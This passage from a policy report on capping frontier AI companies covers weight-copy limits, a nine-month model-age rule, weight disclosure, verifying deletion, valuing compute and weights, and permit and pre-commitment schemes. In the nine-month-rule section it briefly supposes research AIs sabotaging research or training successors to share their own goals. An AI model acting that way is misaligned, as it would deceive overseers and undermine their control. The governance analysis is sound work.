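Limits on copies, sites and access don't have this problem, but they do more to prevent theft than to slow research. Fewer sites and fewer engineers with copying rights leave fewer ways for weights to leak. But one engineer with access to the research model can still start thousands of AI agents, so the number of people with access is a poor measure of how much research the model is doing. The number of running copies does track this, but it changes by the hour and depends on chips, which are easier to count.

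### Using only models that are nine months old

The remaining option is to limit how companies use the weights they hold. In August 2026, AI Futures Project proposed that companies should conduct or assist AI research only with AI systems that finished training some time earlier. Its best guess for the delay was nine months. A company could still train newer models, keep them and sell access to them, so nobody would have to count copies of the weights or prove that they had been deleted.

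The delay matters more when AI is improving quickly. IFP reported that the length of software tasks AI can handle doubles every seven months. At that rate, the newest model could handle tasks about 2.4 times as long as a nine-month-old model could. If the length doubled every three months, the newest model could handle tasks eight times as long.

AI Futures Project considers this a strength, since the rule slows research most if AI begins to accelerate its own development, which is when the risk is highest. People who doubt this will happen may also find the rule easier to accept, because they would expect it to slow research very little. The project also says the rule would delay the point at which AI systems doing research could sabotage it or train their successors to share their own goals. It adds that the public would probably get each model before the company's researchers could use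 it, which gives society some time to respond. The project's modelling suggests that, compared with its proposed minimum shares of compute for customers and safety research, the rule would lead to faster progress at lower capability levels and slower progress at higher ones.

To enforce the rule, auditors would decide whether a model's work counted as AI research. The AI Futures Project thinks this is doable with some iteration. It suggests elsewhere that AI systems could help with auditing, because a company can wipe their memory afterwards to protect its secrets. Clear cases, such as a model designing training experiments, should be easy to judge. But suppose an Alder engineer asks the newest coding assistant to fix a piece of software that both the company's website and its training runs depend on. Banning that would restrict a lot of ordinary engineering, while permitting it would let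 the company justify much of what the rule is meant to stop.

The AI Futures Project would ideally let companies use new models for testing, safety research and monitoring, but would drop these exemptions if they proved too complicated or too easy to abuse. One alternative is to confine safety research to a separate pool of compute and require the company to publish the results.

The training date needs a definition too. Suppose Alder's base model finished training twelve months ago and the company fine-tuned the research model from it four months ago. If fine-tuning resets the training date, Alder can use the base model now but must wait five months for the research model. If it doesn't, Alder could keep improving an old model indefinitely and still count its age from the original training. Resetting the date only after a set amount of extra training might be a reasonable compromise, but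 small amounts of well-chosen training can improve a model a lot, so the threshold would have to be low.

AI Futures Project itself considers the nine-month rule cruder than a well-run system of risk assessments. A company that catches a model trying to pass its goals on to its successor should stop using that model, however old it is, but the rule wouldn't require this. The project also acknowledges that it has evaluated limits on research use in less depth than its main recommendations.

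### Giving the government access to weights

Auditors can't apply any of these limits to models they don't know about. The *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026*, which Senator Mark Warner introduced in the U.S. Senate in July 2026, would make developers disclose some of these models to the government. At least 21 days before releasing a frontier model, a developer would have to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to it, including the weights and the software needed to run it. The developer would also have to enter the model in a federal registry.

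The bill defines a frontier model as any model that performs well, or that someone could modify to perform well, at tasks posing a serious risk to national security, the economy or public safety. A new board would decide how to test for this. A developer that withheld access would have seven days to withdraw the model and hand over access before facing a fine of at least $100,000 a day.

King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026) explains that under the bill, the NSA could only offer guidance, not block a release or order changes. The law firm also found that the bill doesn't specify what happens if testing takes longer than 21 days or if the developer disputes the results. It thought the bill was unlikely to pass before the current Congress ends.

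The bill has a large gap as a basis for a cap because its duties begin when a developer is about to release a model. Alder would have to register its commercial versions if they met the definition, but it could keep using the research model internally without telling anyone, and that model matters most if the aim is to pace automated research. A cap would need to require registration when training finishes. Handing over weights would also probably put another copy outside the company, which is awkward for a regime that tries to minimize copies.

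### What a company can prove about deletion

If a company has to give up a model to stay under a cap, the regulator will want evidence that the weights are gone. For a known drive, an auditor could supply random data, have the company fill the whole drive with it, and then read it back. If everything matches, the drive has no room left for the weights. If the weights are stored in an encrypted file, destroying the key also works, as long as nobody has kept a copy of it.

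Neither method can rule out a copy on a drive that the auditor has never seen, and current research on verification doesn't solve this. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six ways to check compliance with AI rules, including security features in chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and interviews with staff. The paper focuses on uses of thousands of chips over several months. It lists confirming where models and data are located, when someone may be trying to hide them, as an open technical problem.

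Monitoring compute can still make a secret copy less useful. Alder could hide the weights on a drive, but running thousands of copies of the model would take a lot of chips, and inspectors who knew what those chips were doing might notice. Baker and colleagues think these technical methods need much more development before they would be hard to evade. Whistleblower programmes and interviews are closer to ready, though their success depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are. If 40 engineers can copy the weights, investigators would know whom to interview.

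Deleting a model may also set a company back only temporarily. If Alder deleted its base model but kept the data and code, it could train a replacement on 100,000 H100s in about 90 days. In the meantime, its distilled model would retain some of the lost ability. A deletion order is therefore more effective when the company is also short of chips, and a regulator should probably treat it as a ban on use backed by inspections.

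### After publication

Once a model's weights are published, anyone can download them and nobody can recall the copies. The Diffusion Rule did not restrict published models. It also exempted models derived from them, unless the additional training exceeded 2.5 × 10^25 operations or 25 percent of the training operations, whichever was higher. In January 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security judged that the benefits of open models outweighed their risks for the time being, and it knew of none trained with more than 10^26 operations. It also exempted closed models less capable than the best published one, because there would be little reason to steal them.

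Copying these exemptions into a firm-specific cap would create a perverse incentive to publish models. If Alder held seven models and had a limit of three, it could comply by publishing four and keep using all seven, and everyone else would have the four as well. Counting published models against their developer would remove this incentive, but rivals could download the same models without using up any of their own limits. If published models counted against everyone who held them, each company would have to use up part of its cap on models that competitors outside the scheme could use freely.

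Warner's bill also works poorly for models whose weights have been published. A developer that misses the deadline for NSA access can avoid the fine by withdrawing the model from commerce within seven days. Alder could shut down a model on its own servers in minutes, but if it had published the weights, it could take down only its own download page, not the copies others had made.

The nine-month rule works better, because a downloaded model has a training date just as a closed one does. A capped company could not use a rival's new open model in its research until the model was old enough. A chip cap would still limit how many copies the company could run. Neither limit would restrain someone outside the scheme who downloaded the weights, so any decision to withhold the weights from that person has to be made before publication. Under Warner's bill, the NSA would have the weights by then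 but would have no power to stop the release.

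## Valuing compute and weights without a market price

A regulator could put a rough price on most compute, because companies rent chips by the hour and several firms now publish the rental prices. Model weights are much harder to value. For one plausible model, the standard valuation methods give values from $167 million to $5.2 billion, and even a correct price would be a poor guide to how dangerous the model is.

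### When a cap needs a price

A cap in chips or operations needs no dollar figure, but a regulator needs one in these cases:

- The limit is a percentage of the company's capital, so everything that counts towards it needs a dollar value.
- The fine for a breach is supposed to match what the company gained, so someone has to estimate the extra profit.
- The company pledges chips or weights as collateral, so the regulator needs to know what they would fetch in a hurried sale.
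- The government makes a company give up chips or delete a model and owes it compensation, so a court has to work out the owner's loss.

A valuation that suits one purpose can be badly wrong for another. Weights may be worth billions to a developer with the chips, staff and customers to use them, but they would be worth almost nothing as collateral to a regulator that seized them and couldn't safely sell them. Chips make better collateral, but Sachwert Magazin's *Die Milliardenfrage hinter dem KI-Rohstoff Rechenleistung* reports growing doubt among banks and investors about how long chips hold their value.

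### Valuation methods and accounting levels

Appraisers have three basic methods. The cost method takes what an asset cost to make, or what it would cost to replace today. The comparable-sales method starts from the prices of similar assets and adjusts for the differences, as an estate agent does with houses. The income method forecasts the cash that the asset will bring in and discounts later payments:

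value = sum over all years t of (cash in year t) ÷ (1 + r)^t

Here r is the discount rate, which is higher for riskier income. At 15 percent, $100 due in a year is worth about $87 today.

An asset's fair value is the price it would fetch in an orderly sale, and accountants sort fair values into three levels by the evidence behind them. Level 1 values are quoted prices for identical assets in an active market, such as listed shares. Level 2 values rest on other market evidence, such as quotes for similar assets. Level 3 values depend heavily on inputs that nobody outside the company can observe, usually its own forecasts. A chip rental contract valued with a published rent index might be Level 2, while a frontier model's weights would be Level 3.

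### How chips and models appear in company accounts

Company accounts don't solve the problem because they mostly don't record chips and models at fair value. A company normally records the chips it owns at their purchase price and writes that down over their expected life. According to *AI Token Futures Market* (2026), the price of an H100 rose from about $25,000 to over $40,000 during the 2023 shortage. If a company bought one H100 for $25,000 and another for $40,000, and wrote both down in equal yearly amounts over five years, its accounts would show them at $15,000 and $24,000 after two years, even though the chips are identical.

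The expected life of hardware is also a judgement. In annual reports published in early 2025, Amazon shortened the assumed life of some servers and networking equipment from six years to five, citing the faster pace of AI development, while Meta lengthened the assumed life of most of its servers to five and a half years.

Balance sheets also omit some rented compute. Under US rules, companies generally record a lease of specific equipment for more than a year, but not a contract for a cloud service. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude's Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases, substantially all for compute and infrastructure, with $70.7 billion due in the year to September 2027. A cap based on balance-sheet values would give companies a reason to replace leases with service contracts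 for the same chips.

Models that a company develops itself barely appear on its balance sheet, because US accounting rules generally require companies to record research and development as an expense when they incur it. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates that Anthropic spent at least $5.93 billion on compute for training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026, and says that the company's research and development costs are mostly compute of this kind. Recording that spending as an expense leaves no asset for Claude on the balance sheet. If another company bought Anthropic, it would have to record the acquired technology at an estimated fair value, so the recorded value of the same weights could rise from roughly zero to many billions of dollars.

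Anthropic's accounts contain one very large estimate, though it concerns the company's own financing. Anthropic had issued convertible notes, which are loans that investors can swap for shares. The notes rose in value as the company did, and accounting rules treat that increase as a loss for Anthropic. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books on what it costs to build* gives the charge for these notes and similar instruments as $1 billion in 2023, $5.4 billion in 2024, $34.3 billion in 2025 and $72.4 billion in the first half of 2026. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) confirms that its shares had no public market before the offering, so there was no quoted share price from which to calculate the charge.

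This affects any limit tied to capital. Suppose a company has $100 billion of capital and may hold risky assets worth up to 10 percent of that. A $72.4 billion charge of this kind would cut its limit from $10 billion to under $2.8 billion, although it had lost no cash and investors valued it more highly than before. The limit would rise again when the notes became shares. The newsletter writer thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, advises treating the notes as already converted and ignoring the "loss". A regulator could do the same, but it would then be writing its own definition of capital.

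### What compute indexes and futures price

Compute lacked a public price until recently. In May 2025, the pricing-data company Silicon Data (2025) launched a daily index of the hourly rent of an H100. The index drew on 3.5 million prices from rental platforms and adjusted for the type of H100, its location and the platform's conditions. *The AI Boom Needs a Market for Compute* (Salmon, 2025), published after the index launched, still describes buyers having to call a cloud company for a quote.

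Chip rents fluctuate widely. According to Al Bayan's *بورصة شيكاغو تدرج قدرات الحوسبة في المشتقات المالية*, an H100 rented for $8 an hour in early 2024 and less than $2 in late 2025. The article gives a more recent rent of $2.77, compared with $5.86 for the newer B200. Another index, cited in Semafor's *The future of AI is an AI futures market*, shows the H100's rent rising 63 percent in one month.

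Price swings like these would make a cap set in dollars unstable. A company allowed to use up to $5 billion of compute a year, valued at market rents, could have run about 71,000 H100s around the clock at the early 2024 price and more than 285,000 at the late 2025 price. The cap would have loosened fourfold without anyone deciding to loosen it. It would also tighten in every shortage, when companies are already struggling to get chips.

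In August, CME Group (2026), which runs several of the largest US derivatives exchanges, announced two futures contracts on these rents, one for the H100 and one for the B200. A futures contract fixes a price today for a later date. Each contract covers 730 hours, or about a month, on one chip (*From Nominal Capacity to Deliverable Compute*, 2026). At the rents above, an H100 contract is worth about $2,000 and a B200 contract about $4,300.

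The contracts settle in cash, so no chips change hands. Suppose a developer expects to rent 1,000 H100s for a month next summer and buys 1,000 contracts at $2.77 an hour. If the index is at $4 when they settle, the developer receives $1.23 for each of 730,000 hours, or about $898,000, which offsets its higher rental bill. If the index has fallen to $2, the developer pays about $562,000 but rents its chips more cheaply.

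CME had planned to start trading compute futures on 5 October, but the US derivatives regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), extended its review to 9 November, according to Sachwert Magazin. UDN's *美期貨交易委員會延後核准算力期貨 交易所受挫*, citing the Financial Times, reports that US trading will start at the beginning of 2027 at the earliest. In Europe, Compute Desk (2026), another index company, announced on 3 December the first compute futures on an EU-regulated exchange. They cover the H100, H200, B200 and B300, and only approved professional traders can use them.

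There are now hourly prices for particular Nvidia chips, but they aren't the price of a frontier developer's compute. Semafor points out that two of the main index companies, Silicon Data and Ornn, can't see the largest companies' contracts and rely on the more volatile short-term prices of smaller cloud companies. Compute Desk says it uses verified private deals for large blocks of reserved capacity, which should be closer to what a frontier developer pays. But a developer may also use Google's or Amazon's own chips, which none of these contracts cover, and pay for them under a deal that also involves investment in the developer.

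In its *Request for Comment on the Listing of Compute Derivatives Contracts* (2026), the CFTC says its preliminary understanding is that private, undisclosed agreements carry most of the economic value in the market, and that prices can vary dramatically by provider, region and contract type. The CFTC also asks whether a cloud company could manipulate an index by changing its advertised rates or moving capacity on or off the platforms the index tracks. *AI Token Futures Market* adds that Nvidia sells over 80 percent of high-end AI chips, so its pricing decisions largely set the price of the hardware.

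Such an index would probably be good enough for estimating a fine or checking a company's accounts. It would be a worse basis for the cap itself, because some capped companies, such as Google, also rent out large amounts of compute and could influence the index.

### One model, several values

Suppose Alder, the hypothetical company from the previous section, trains a new model for $500 million. It expects customers to pay $10 billion for the model's services over four years: $5 billion in the first year, then $3 billion, $1.5 billion and $0.5 billion. Better algorithms and cheaper chips would let Alder or a competent rival build an equally capable model a year later for a third of the cost, or about $167 million.

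Alder's $500 million cost figure depends on which expenses it includes and when Alder rented its chips, although it looks like the firmest number. Casper and colleagues, for example, leave out human labour and hardware purchases. Alder's earlier base model took 216 million H100-hours, which would have cost about $1.7 billion at the early 2024 rent and $430 million at the late 2025 rent.

Replacement cost is the better version of this method for most purposes, since nobody would pay $500 million for something they could build for $167 million. But building takes a year, and in this example the first year brings in half the revenue.

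**Expected income.** Alder must pay for the chips that serve its customers out of its $10 billion in revenue. Tom's Hardware estimates that in the first half of 2026, Anthropic kept 66 cents of each dollar of revenue after serving costs, partner fees and marketing. At that rate, Alder would keep $6.6 billion. Discounted at 15 percent a year, and assuming each year's income arrives at the end of the year, this is worth $5.2 billion today. A more cautious appraiser might use 30 percent, which gives $4.3 billion. If rivals rebuild the model after a year and take all of Alder's customers, Alder earns only the first year's income, which is worth $2.9 billion even at 15 percent.

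The error in the forecast could easily be larger than any of these adjustments. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was about 14 times what it had been a year earlier. A forecast of even fivefold growth would have been almost two-thirds too low.

A deeper problem with the income method is that weights earn nothing by themselves. The $5.2 billion also depends on Alder's chips, engineers, brand and existing customers, and there is no obviously right way to divide it between these and the weights. A regulator that valued the chips separately and then attributed all of the income to the weights would count some of it twice.

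**Comparable sales** are scarce because developers rarely sell weights outright, and if someone has published an equally good model for free, the comparable price is zero. Share prices are the nearest substitute, but a share in Anthropic covers the whole company, including models it hasn't built yet. Investors also disagree about what the company is worth. Observer notes that Anthropic was valued at $965 billion in May 2026 and was reported to be worth $2 trillion before it began marketing its shares, while the top of its November price range implied about $1.02 trillion.

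| Method | Value of Alder's model |
|---|---|
| Original cost | $500 million |
| Cost of rebuilding a year later | $167 million |
| Expected income, discounted at 15 percent | $5.2 billion |
| Expected income, discounted at 30 percent | $4.3 billion |
| Expected income if rivals take over after a year | $2.9 billion |
| Comparable sales | No reliable figure |

If Alder could hold weights worth up to $5 billion, it could keep 30 such models at the lowest of these values and none at the highest. Alder would argue for the lowest value when applying the cap, but for the highest if the government ordered it to delete the model and owed it compensation. The government could discourage this by making Alder declare a single value for both purposes. Economists have suggested a similar rule for property taxes, under which owners declare a value and must sell to anyone who offers it. Alder might still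 understate the value if it thought a deletion order was unlikely.

### What happened when banks valued assets with models

Banks have far more experience than AI companies with assets that are hard to price, yet people with money at stake have still skewed the valuations or disputed them.

The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's 2011 report describes a dispute between Goldman Sachs and the insurer AIG, which had sold Goldman protection against losses on mortgage-backed securities. AIG had to hand over collateral if the securities lost value, but by 2007 hardly anyone was trading them. That July, Goldman used its own estimates to demand $1.8 billion. AIG disputed the prices and in August paid $450 million, a quarter of the original demand. The two sides kept arguing, even though both were sophisticated companies and their contract provided for exactly this situation.

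At JPMorgan Chase in 2012, the bias came from inside the bank. Traders in its investment office held huge positions in credit derivatives, which they had normally valued at the middle of the range of prices dealers quoted. As losses grew, they moved their valuations towards whichever end of the range made the losses look smaller. A 2013 US Senate subcommittee investigation found that the bank's own accounting review had at first accepted these values. JPMorgan later cut its reported profit for the quarter by $459 million. Outside quotes were available to check these values, but there would be none for Alder's weights.

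Both cases became famous because they went wrong, so they can't show how common the problem is. Song, Thomas and Yi (2010), in *The Accounting Review*, studied a broader group, using US banks' quarterly reports from 2008 to test how closely share prices tracked the values banks gave for assets at each level. Investors gave less weight to Level 3 values than to Level 1 and Level 2 values, but the gap was smaller at banks with stronger governance, such as more independent boards. The gap is evidence that investors distrusted Level 3 values, but it doesn't prove those values were biased, since investors may simply dislike assets that are hard to sell, and 2008 was an unusual year. The smaller gap at better-governed banks does suggest that independent checks make model-based values more believable.

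A regulator could copy some of those checks by requiring an outside appraiser, publishing the permitted discount rates and comparing each forecast with the model's later earnings. This would narrow the range for Alder's model, but probably not enough for a hard limit, because honest appraisers could still disagree about when rivals will catch up.

### Why a correct price would still be a poor measure of danger

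Even if someone found the correct price, it would measure the model's value to its owner, whereas a cap is meant to protect everyone else.

Alder's models include a medical model and a research model, whose risks here are invented for illustration. The medical model is worth $5 billion to Alder and has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing $1 billion of damage to other people, an expected harm of $100,000. The research model has no customers and would sell for perhaps $500 million, but it has a 1 percent chance of causing $500 billion of damage, an expected harm of $5 billion. A limit on the total value of Alder's weights would treat the medical model as ten times as important as the research model.

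If Alder were legally liable for the damage, the price of the research model would reflect some of the danger, but not all of it. If the whole company is worth $20 billion, that is the most it can lose. A 1 percent chance of that loss costs its owners an expected $200 million, so liability would lower the model's price by about $200 million, while the expected harm to others is $5 billion.

A model's price can also fall while its danger stays the same or rises. If thieves leak the research model's weights, anyone can get them for free, so their sale price collapses and the danger rises. After a year, the cost of rebuilding the model has fallen by two-thirds, though the model can do everything it could before. Salmon quotes Kelly Littlepage, who runs the exchange company OneChronos, on how being unable to resell an asset can hurt its value. A security rule that banned selling weights would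 therefore lower their value under a dollar limit without reducing what the company that held them could do with them.

Chips are less prone to this because a chip's performance is fixed and a physical count already tracks it fairly well. Pricing chips adds noise. An H100 rented for $8 an hour in early 2024 and under $2 in late 2025, with no change in its computing power.

In *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, Christoph proposes limiting compute through tradable permits. Trading would create a market price only for permission to use compute. Because "[c]ompute is not harm," he would also have independent evaluators assess each developer's safeguards and the risk of misuse. Developers that did badly would need more permits per unit of compute, regardless of what their models would sell for.

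## Setting the level of each firm's cap

A regulator could give every company the same cap, cap each one at its past use, limit some uses to a share of its compute, apply an industry benchmark, auction permits, or let each company propose its own limit. Each method favours some companies over others. The most developed proposals limit the share of compute that goes to making models more capable, although the regulator would probably also need an absolute ceiling. Better algorithms will let companies do more with the same compute, so any cap will become looser over time, but researchers disagree widely about how quickly.

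### Who gains from each method

The five developers in Epoch AI's estimates were using a total of about 6.1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. An equal split would give each 1.23 million. OpenAI would have to give up 30 percent of its compute and Google DeepMind 23 percent, while Anthropic could increase its compute by 3 percent and SpaceXAI could double its own. The regulator would have to choose only one number, which would leave little room for favouritism.

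An equal limit per model does much less to make companies equal, because a large company could still run more models at the limit than a small one. Keep the Future Human's *How to not build AGI*, for example, proposes hard limits of 10^27 FLOP on the computation behind any model's output and 10^20 FLOP per second on the rate at which a model runs.

Established developers would find a freeze at past use easier to accept, because none of them has to switch anything off at the start. It also locks in their ranking and leaves a newcomer with nothing. Emissions regulators call this grandfathering, and Bornstein and Bedi (2026), in *AI Cap-and-Trade*, give the usual formula:

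allowance = γ × past use

Here γ is a factor between 0 and 1 that shrinks the allowances over time.

The level of a firm's cap depends heavily on the baseline date. A baseline at the start of 2025 would give OpenAI 386,000 H100-equivalents, and one at the end of that year would give it 1.74 million. The fastest-growing firms lose most from an early date. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work* (2026), Anthropic's compute spending is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. At those rates, capping both companies at what they spent a year ago would limit Anthropic to a quarter of its current spending and OpenAI to a third.

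Companies can also inflate their baselines. Suppose a regulator announces that each company's cap will equal its compute use next December. A company that had planned to use a million H100-equivalents could rent another 500,000 for that month, run anything on them, and keep a cap of 1.5 million for years. Setting the baseline from a period before the announcement prevents this if the records are good enough. Averaging over two years also helps, since the same surge would add only about 21,000 to the cap, but it lowers the cap of any company that has grown quickly.

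In an auction, the regulator sets only the total, and companies bid for permits that each cover part of it. The permits go to whoever can pay the most, so one company could end up with nearly all of them unless the regulator also limits how many each bidder can buy.

| Method | Companies it favours | What the regulator has to know |
|---|---|---|
| Equal absolute limit | Smaller developers | The total it wants to allow |
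| Freeze at past use | Large, established developers | Each company's use in the baseline period |
| Share of the company's own compute | Companies with big fleets and many customers | What each company's chips are doing |
| Industry benchmark | Efficient companies | Every company's output and efficiency |
| Auction | Companies with the most money or the most to gain | The total it wants to allow |
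| Company's own proposal | Companies with ambitious plans, unless a high number costs them something | What extra compute is worth to each company |

These are the requirements for setting the number. Checking compliance takes more information under every method.

### Reserving compute for customers and safety research

AI Futures Project would make each frontier company use at least 70 percent of its compute for external inference and, in time, at least 25 percent for safety research that it publishes. At most 5 percent is left for capability research, which covers the training, experiments and internal use of AI that make models more capable. A company with one million H100-equivalents would have to divide them like this:

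| Use | Share | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| External inference | At least 70% | At least 700,000 |
| Published safety research | At least 25% | At least 250,000 |
| Capability research | At most 5% | At most 50,000 |

The 70 percent minimum suits companies that already have plenty of customers. In the accounts that Gan cited for one frontier lab, serving paying customers took at most 27 percent of compute spending. A lab that divided a million H100-equivalents that way would have to find customers for another 430,000 or leave a large part of its fleet idle.

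A company could also disguise research as customer service. It could sell access to an outside firm, which would use the model to generate training data and sell the data back. AI Futures Project therefore proposes that companies agree not to buy AI-generated data from outside and not to train on anything they save while serving customers.

AI Futures Project relies on publication because safety research is so hard to tell from capability research. Suppose a company's researchers use its safety allocation to find a way of training models at half the cost. The company has paid for the whole experiment, but once it publishes the method, every competitor can use it. A company that wanted an advantage would do better to run the experiment in its 50,000-chip capability allocation, where it can keep the result secret. Auditors then only have to check that the company published the work, not judge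 what the work was for.

This seems right for a company in the lead. A company that has fallen behind, or that publishes its models anyway, loses less by sharing. Developers outside the scheme, including foreign ones, also get the results for free.

Requiring too much publication can also make the research less useful. If a company had to publish all the code, it might keep its best models and algorithms out of safety experiments, which would make the findings less relevant to the systems people worry about. AI Futures Project suggests starting with a safety minimum of about 5 percent, low enough that little would be lost if companies spent all of it on capability research. Companies would publish all results and most code, with exceptions agreed in advance for things like a model's design. Researchers could ask outside auditors for further redactions, and the auditors would make sure that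 any capability advance was still published. The minimum would rise to 25 percent once the arrangement was producing safety research without too much capability progress.

Even then, the project's modelling assumes that the safety allocation would advance capabilities as much as another 5 percent of compute used for capability research. For the company above, the effective allowance for capability research would be closer to 100,000 H100-equivalents than 50,000.

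Like any percentage cap, this one would allow each firm more as the fleet grew. AI Futures Project lists absolute limits as an alternative. A combined cap of 5 percent or 50,000, whichever is lower, would stop that growth at 50,000.

In November, two of the project's researchers proposed a simpler version in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026). It would cap the share of compute used for capability research directly and let the company choose what to do with the rest. In their example, capability research falls from 64 percent of a company's compute to 19 percent, while serving customers rises from 19 percent to 51 percent. They also consider a 15 percent cap from January 2027, which they estimate would delay an AI-driven acceleration of AI research by a year. For a company with one million H100-equivalents, that cap would allow 150,000 for capability research, three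 times what the August minimums leave. The drawback of the simpler rule is that someone must again decide which research counts as capability research.

Both versions depend on trustworthy reports of how companies use their chips. Lifland (2026) argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that nearly every proposal short of switching chips off needs such reports, because a company can break almost any limit on research by using unmonitored compute. A regulator could start by requiring only the reports, which would give it an honest baseline before companies knew the cap.

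### Permits that companies can trade

Bornstein and Bedi have different aims from the AI Futures Project. They want to reduce AI's energy use and help smaller companies compete, and they propose tradable allowances for inference only. Each year the government would give every covered company a free allowance of power, which it could use, sell or save for later:

allowance = output × benchmark × assistance factor

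Output is the number of operations the company performs for its customers. The benchmark is the power per operation that the government considers efficient, perhaps the level that the best tenth of companies achieve. The assistance factor is normally 1, but the government could lower it for a company that broke the previous year's cap or raise it for one that runs on clean energy.

Suppose two companies each perform 10^27 operations a year and both have an assistance factor of 1. The first uses 20 percent less power per operation than the benchmark, so its allowance covers 1.25 × 10^27 operations and it can sell its spare permits. The second uses 25 percent more, so its allowance covers only 0.8 × 10^27 operations and it must buy permits, become more efficient or serve fewer customers.

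Bornstein and Bedi reject equal allowances because a company with hundreds of millions of users would have to turn many of them away. But if the formula includes output, a company that triples its operations also triples its allowance, so total compute can keep growing as long as each operation uses little enough power. The formula also gives companies a reason to run pointless queries, since these raise measured output. The paper points to the EU's carbon market, which uses a two-year rolling average of output. Averaging would make inflating output less effective, but it would also leave a company that grows threefold a year permanently short of permits.

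Bornstein and Bedi exempt training because they think a cap on all FLOP would be harsh and would damage research. The exemption works against the goal of slowing automated AI research, since a company short of inference permits could move its chips into training.

Their mathematical model explains how trading reduces use. A company performs x operations, each of which costs a to run. Its model's error is x^(−k), so more computing gives better results, and a larger k means that the error falls faster. Without permits, the company balances error against cost by choosing

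x = (k ÷ a)^(1/(k+1))

If permits trade at a price b per operation, it chooses

x = (k ÷ (a + b))^(1/(k+1))

Every operation now costs b more, because the company must either buy a permit for it or give up the chance to sell one. With k = 1 and both prices at 0.01, use falls from 10 units to about 7.1.

The paper's numerical experiments plot these formulas for a range of prices. In every case use falls, and companies gain if their allowances are big enough, which in the example just given means more than about 8.3 units. But if all companies were identical and each received 10 units, they would all want to sell 2.9 and none would want to buy, so the permit price would collapse and use would return to 10. For the price to stay at 0.01, allowances would have to average 7.1, and the typical company would then be slightly worse off than with no scheme. The plots don't show this because the model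 takes the permit price as given.

When companies can trade permits freely, their individual caps mostly determine who pays whom, which is awkward for a policy built on firm-specific caps. A company's own allowance doesn't appear in the formula for how much it computes. If given 5 units it buys permits, and if given 15 it sells them, but it uses 7.1 units either way.

Christoph's proposed risk-weighted permits apply to training instead. The regulator would decide which training runs are high-stakes and cap their total compute in each period. A multiplier would adjust each developer's permits for risk. Christoph gives no figures for it, but if it were 0.8 for a developer with strong safeguards and 1.5 for a careless one, Alder's training run of 3.1 × 10^26 operations would need permits for about 2.5 × 10^26 in the first case and 4.7 × 10^26 in the second.

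Unlike plain chip caps, the multiplier gives companies a financial reason to improve their safeguards. It also means that the number of permits alone no longer determines how much training is allowed. If every developer's multiplier fell from 1 to 0.8, the same permits would cover 25 percent more compute. Allowing that extra compute is fine if the safeguards have made training safer, but it is a serious mistake if evaluators have rated them too generously.

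Christoph would use auction revenue to pay for auditing and evaluation in countries that have little capacity for either. He also warns against repeating the EU carbon market's early mistake, when regulators issued too many permits and the price crashed. They later tightened the cap, and he says the emissions it covers have fallen by roughly 47 percent since 2005. AI regulators might have less time to correct caps that they initially set too high.

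### Letting the company name its own limit

In the 1990s, economists at the US Federal Reserve proposed letting banks set their own limits. Large banks were trading more and more securities, and they understood the risks of their own positions better than regulators could. The Federal Reserve Board requested comment on this "pre-commitment" approach in *Capital Requirements for Market Risk* (1995). A bank would state the most it expected to lose from trading over the next few months and hold that much capital. If it lost more, it would pay a penalty.

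Kupiec and O'Brien (1997), in *The Pre-Commitment Approach*, analyse a penalty proportional to the excess:

penalty = rate × (loss − commitment), if the loss is larger

A bank that commits $100 million and loses $130 million would pay $60 million at a rate of 2.

The bank has a reason to be honest because naming too high a figure ties up capital unnecessarily, while naming too low a figure risks the fine. Suppose each dollar of committed capital costs the bank 2 cents a quarter. At a penalty rate of 2, committing one more dollar saves $2 in fines whenever losses exceed the commitment, so the bank gains by adding capital until the chance of such losses falls to 1 percent (0.02 ÷ 2). A regulator that wanted the bank to be safer would raise the penalty rate.

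If capital costs another bank 4 cents, the same penalty leads it to accept a 2 percent chance of a breach. Parkinson (1998), in *Commentary*, explained that the right penalty depends on each bank's cost of capital and investment opportunities, which regulators cannot find out. Kupiec and O'Brien thought that setting penalties bank by bank would require an insider's knowledge and would probably be politically unworkable.

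One study tested uniform penalties on 12 simulated banks. US deposit insurance encourages banks to gamble, because the owners keep the gains while the insurer covers part of the losses. Without any capital rules, this gambling was worth 69.0 units to the 12 banks together. A penalty rate of 1 removed 47.8 of those units, a rate of 2 removed another 10.6, and a rate of 3 removed only 0.8 more. The banks that still gambled typically had few profitable loans and a lot of insured deposits. Penalties do little to deter a bank that expects to fail, because it doesn't expect to pay them.

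Ten banks tried the approach for a year from October 1996. None lost more than it had committed, and Considine (1998) reported in *Pilot Exercise* that the banks considered the approach viable. They generally committed much less capital than the standard rules would have required. But no bank had a losing quarter, so, as Parkinson pointed out, they would all have passed with commitments of zero. The banks also wanted the only penalty for a breach to be public disclosure.

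Other economists were sceptical. Prescott (1997), in *The Pre-Commitment Approach in a Model of Regulatory Banking Capital*, found the proposed fines inefficient and potentially very high. Dowd (2002), in *Assessing the Pre‐Commitment Approach to Bank Capital Regulation*, concluded that the approach works only for banks that cannot fail, and that those banks don't need it. By 1998 the international committee that writes bank capital rules was not actively considering the approach.

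Nobody seems to have proposed pre-commitment for compute, but it could be adapted. An AI company would state how much compute it will use for capability research next quarter, publish the number, and pay a penalty that rises with any excess. The regulator wouldn't have to guess how much the company needed. Publication might also add some pressure to comply, since the Federal Reserve expected a bank's share price to fall and its borrowing costs to rise if it broke a public commitment.

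This approach does not transfer well from banks to AI companies because an AI company has no reason to avoid naming a high limit. A bank that commits to a high figure must hold more capital, while an AI company could name ten million H100-equivalents and never breach its limit. The regulator would have to charge for the limit itself. A fee of $500 a year per H100-equivalent would discourage absurdly high figures, but it would add only about 2 percent to the cost of renting an H100 for a year, which is roughly $24,000 at $2.77 an hour. The company would probably name the amount it already planned to use. A fee large enough to change its plans would amount to a tax on compute.

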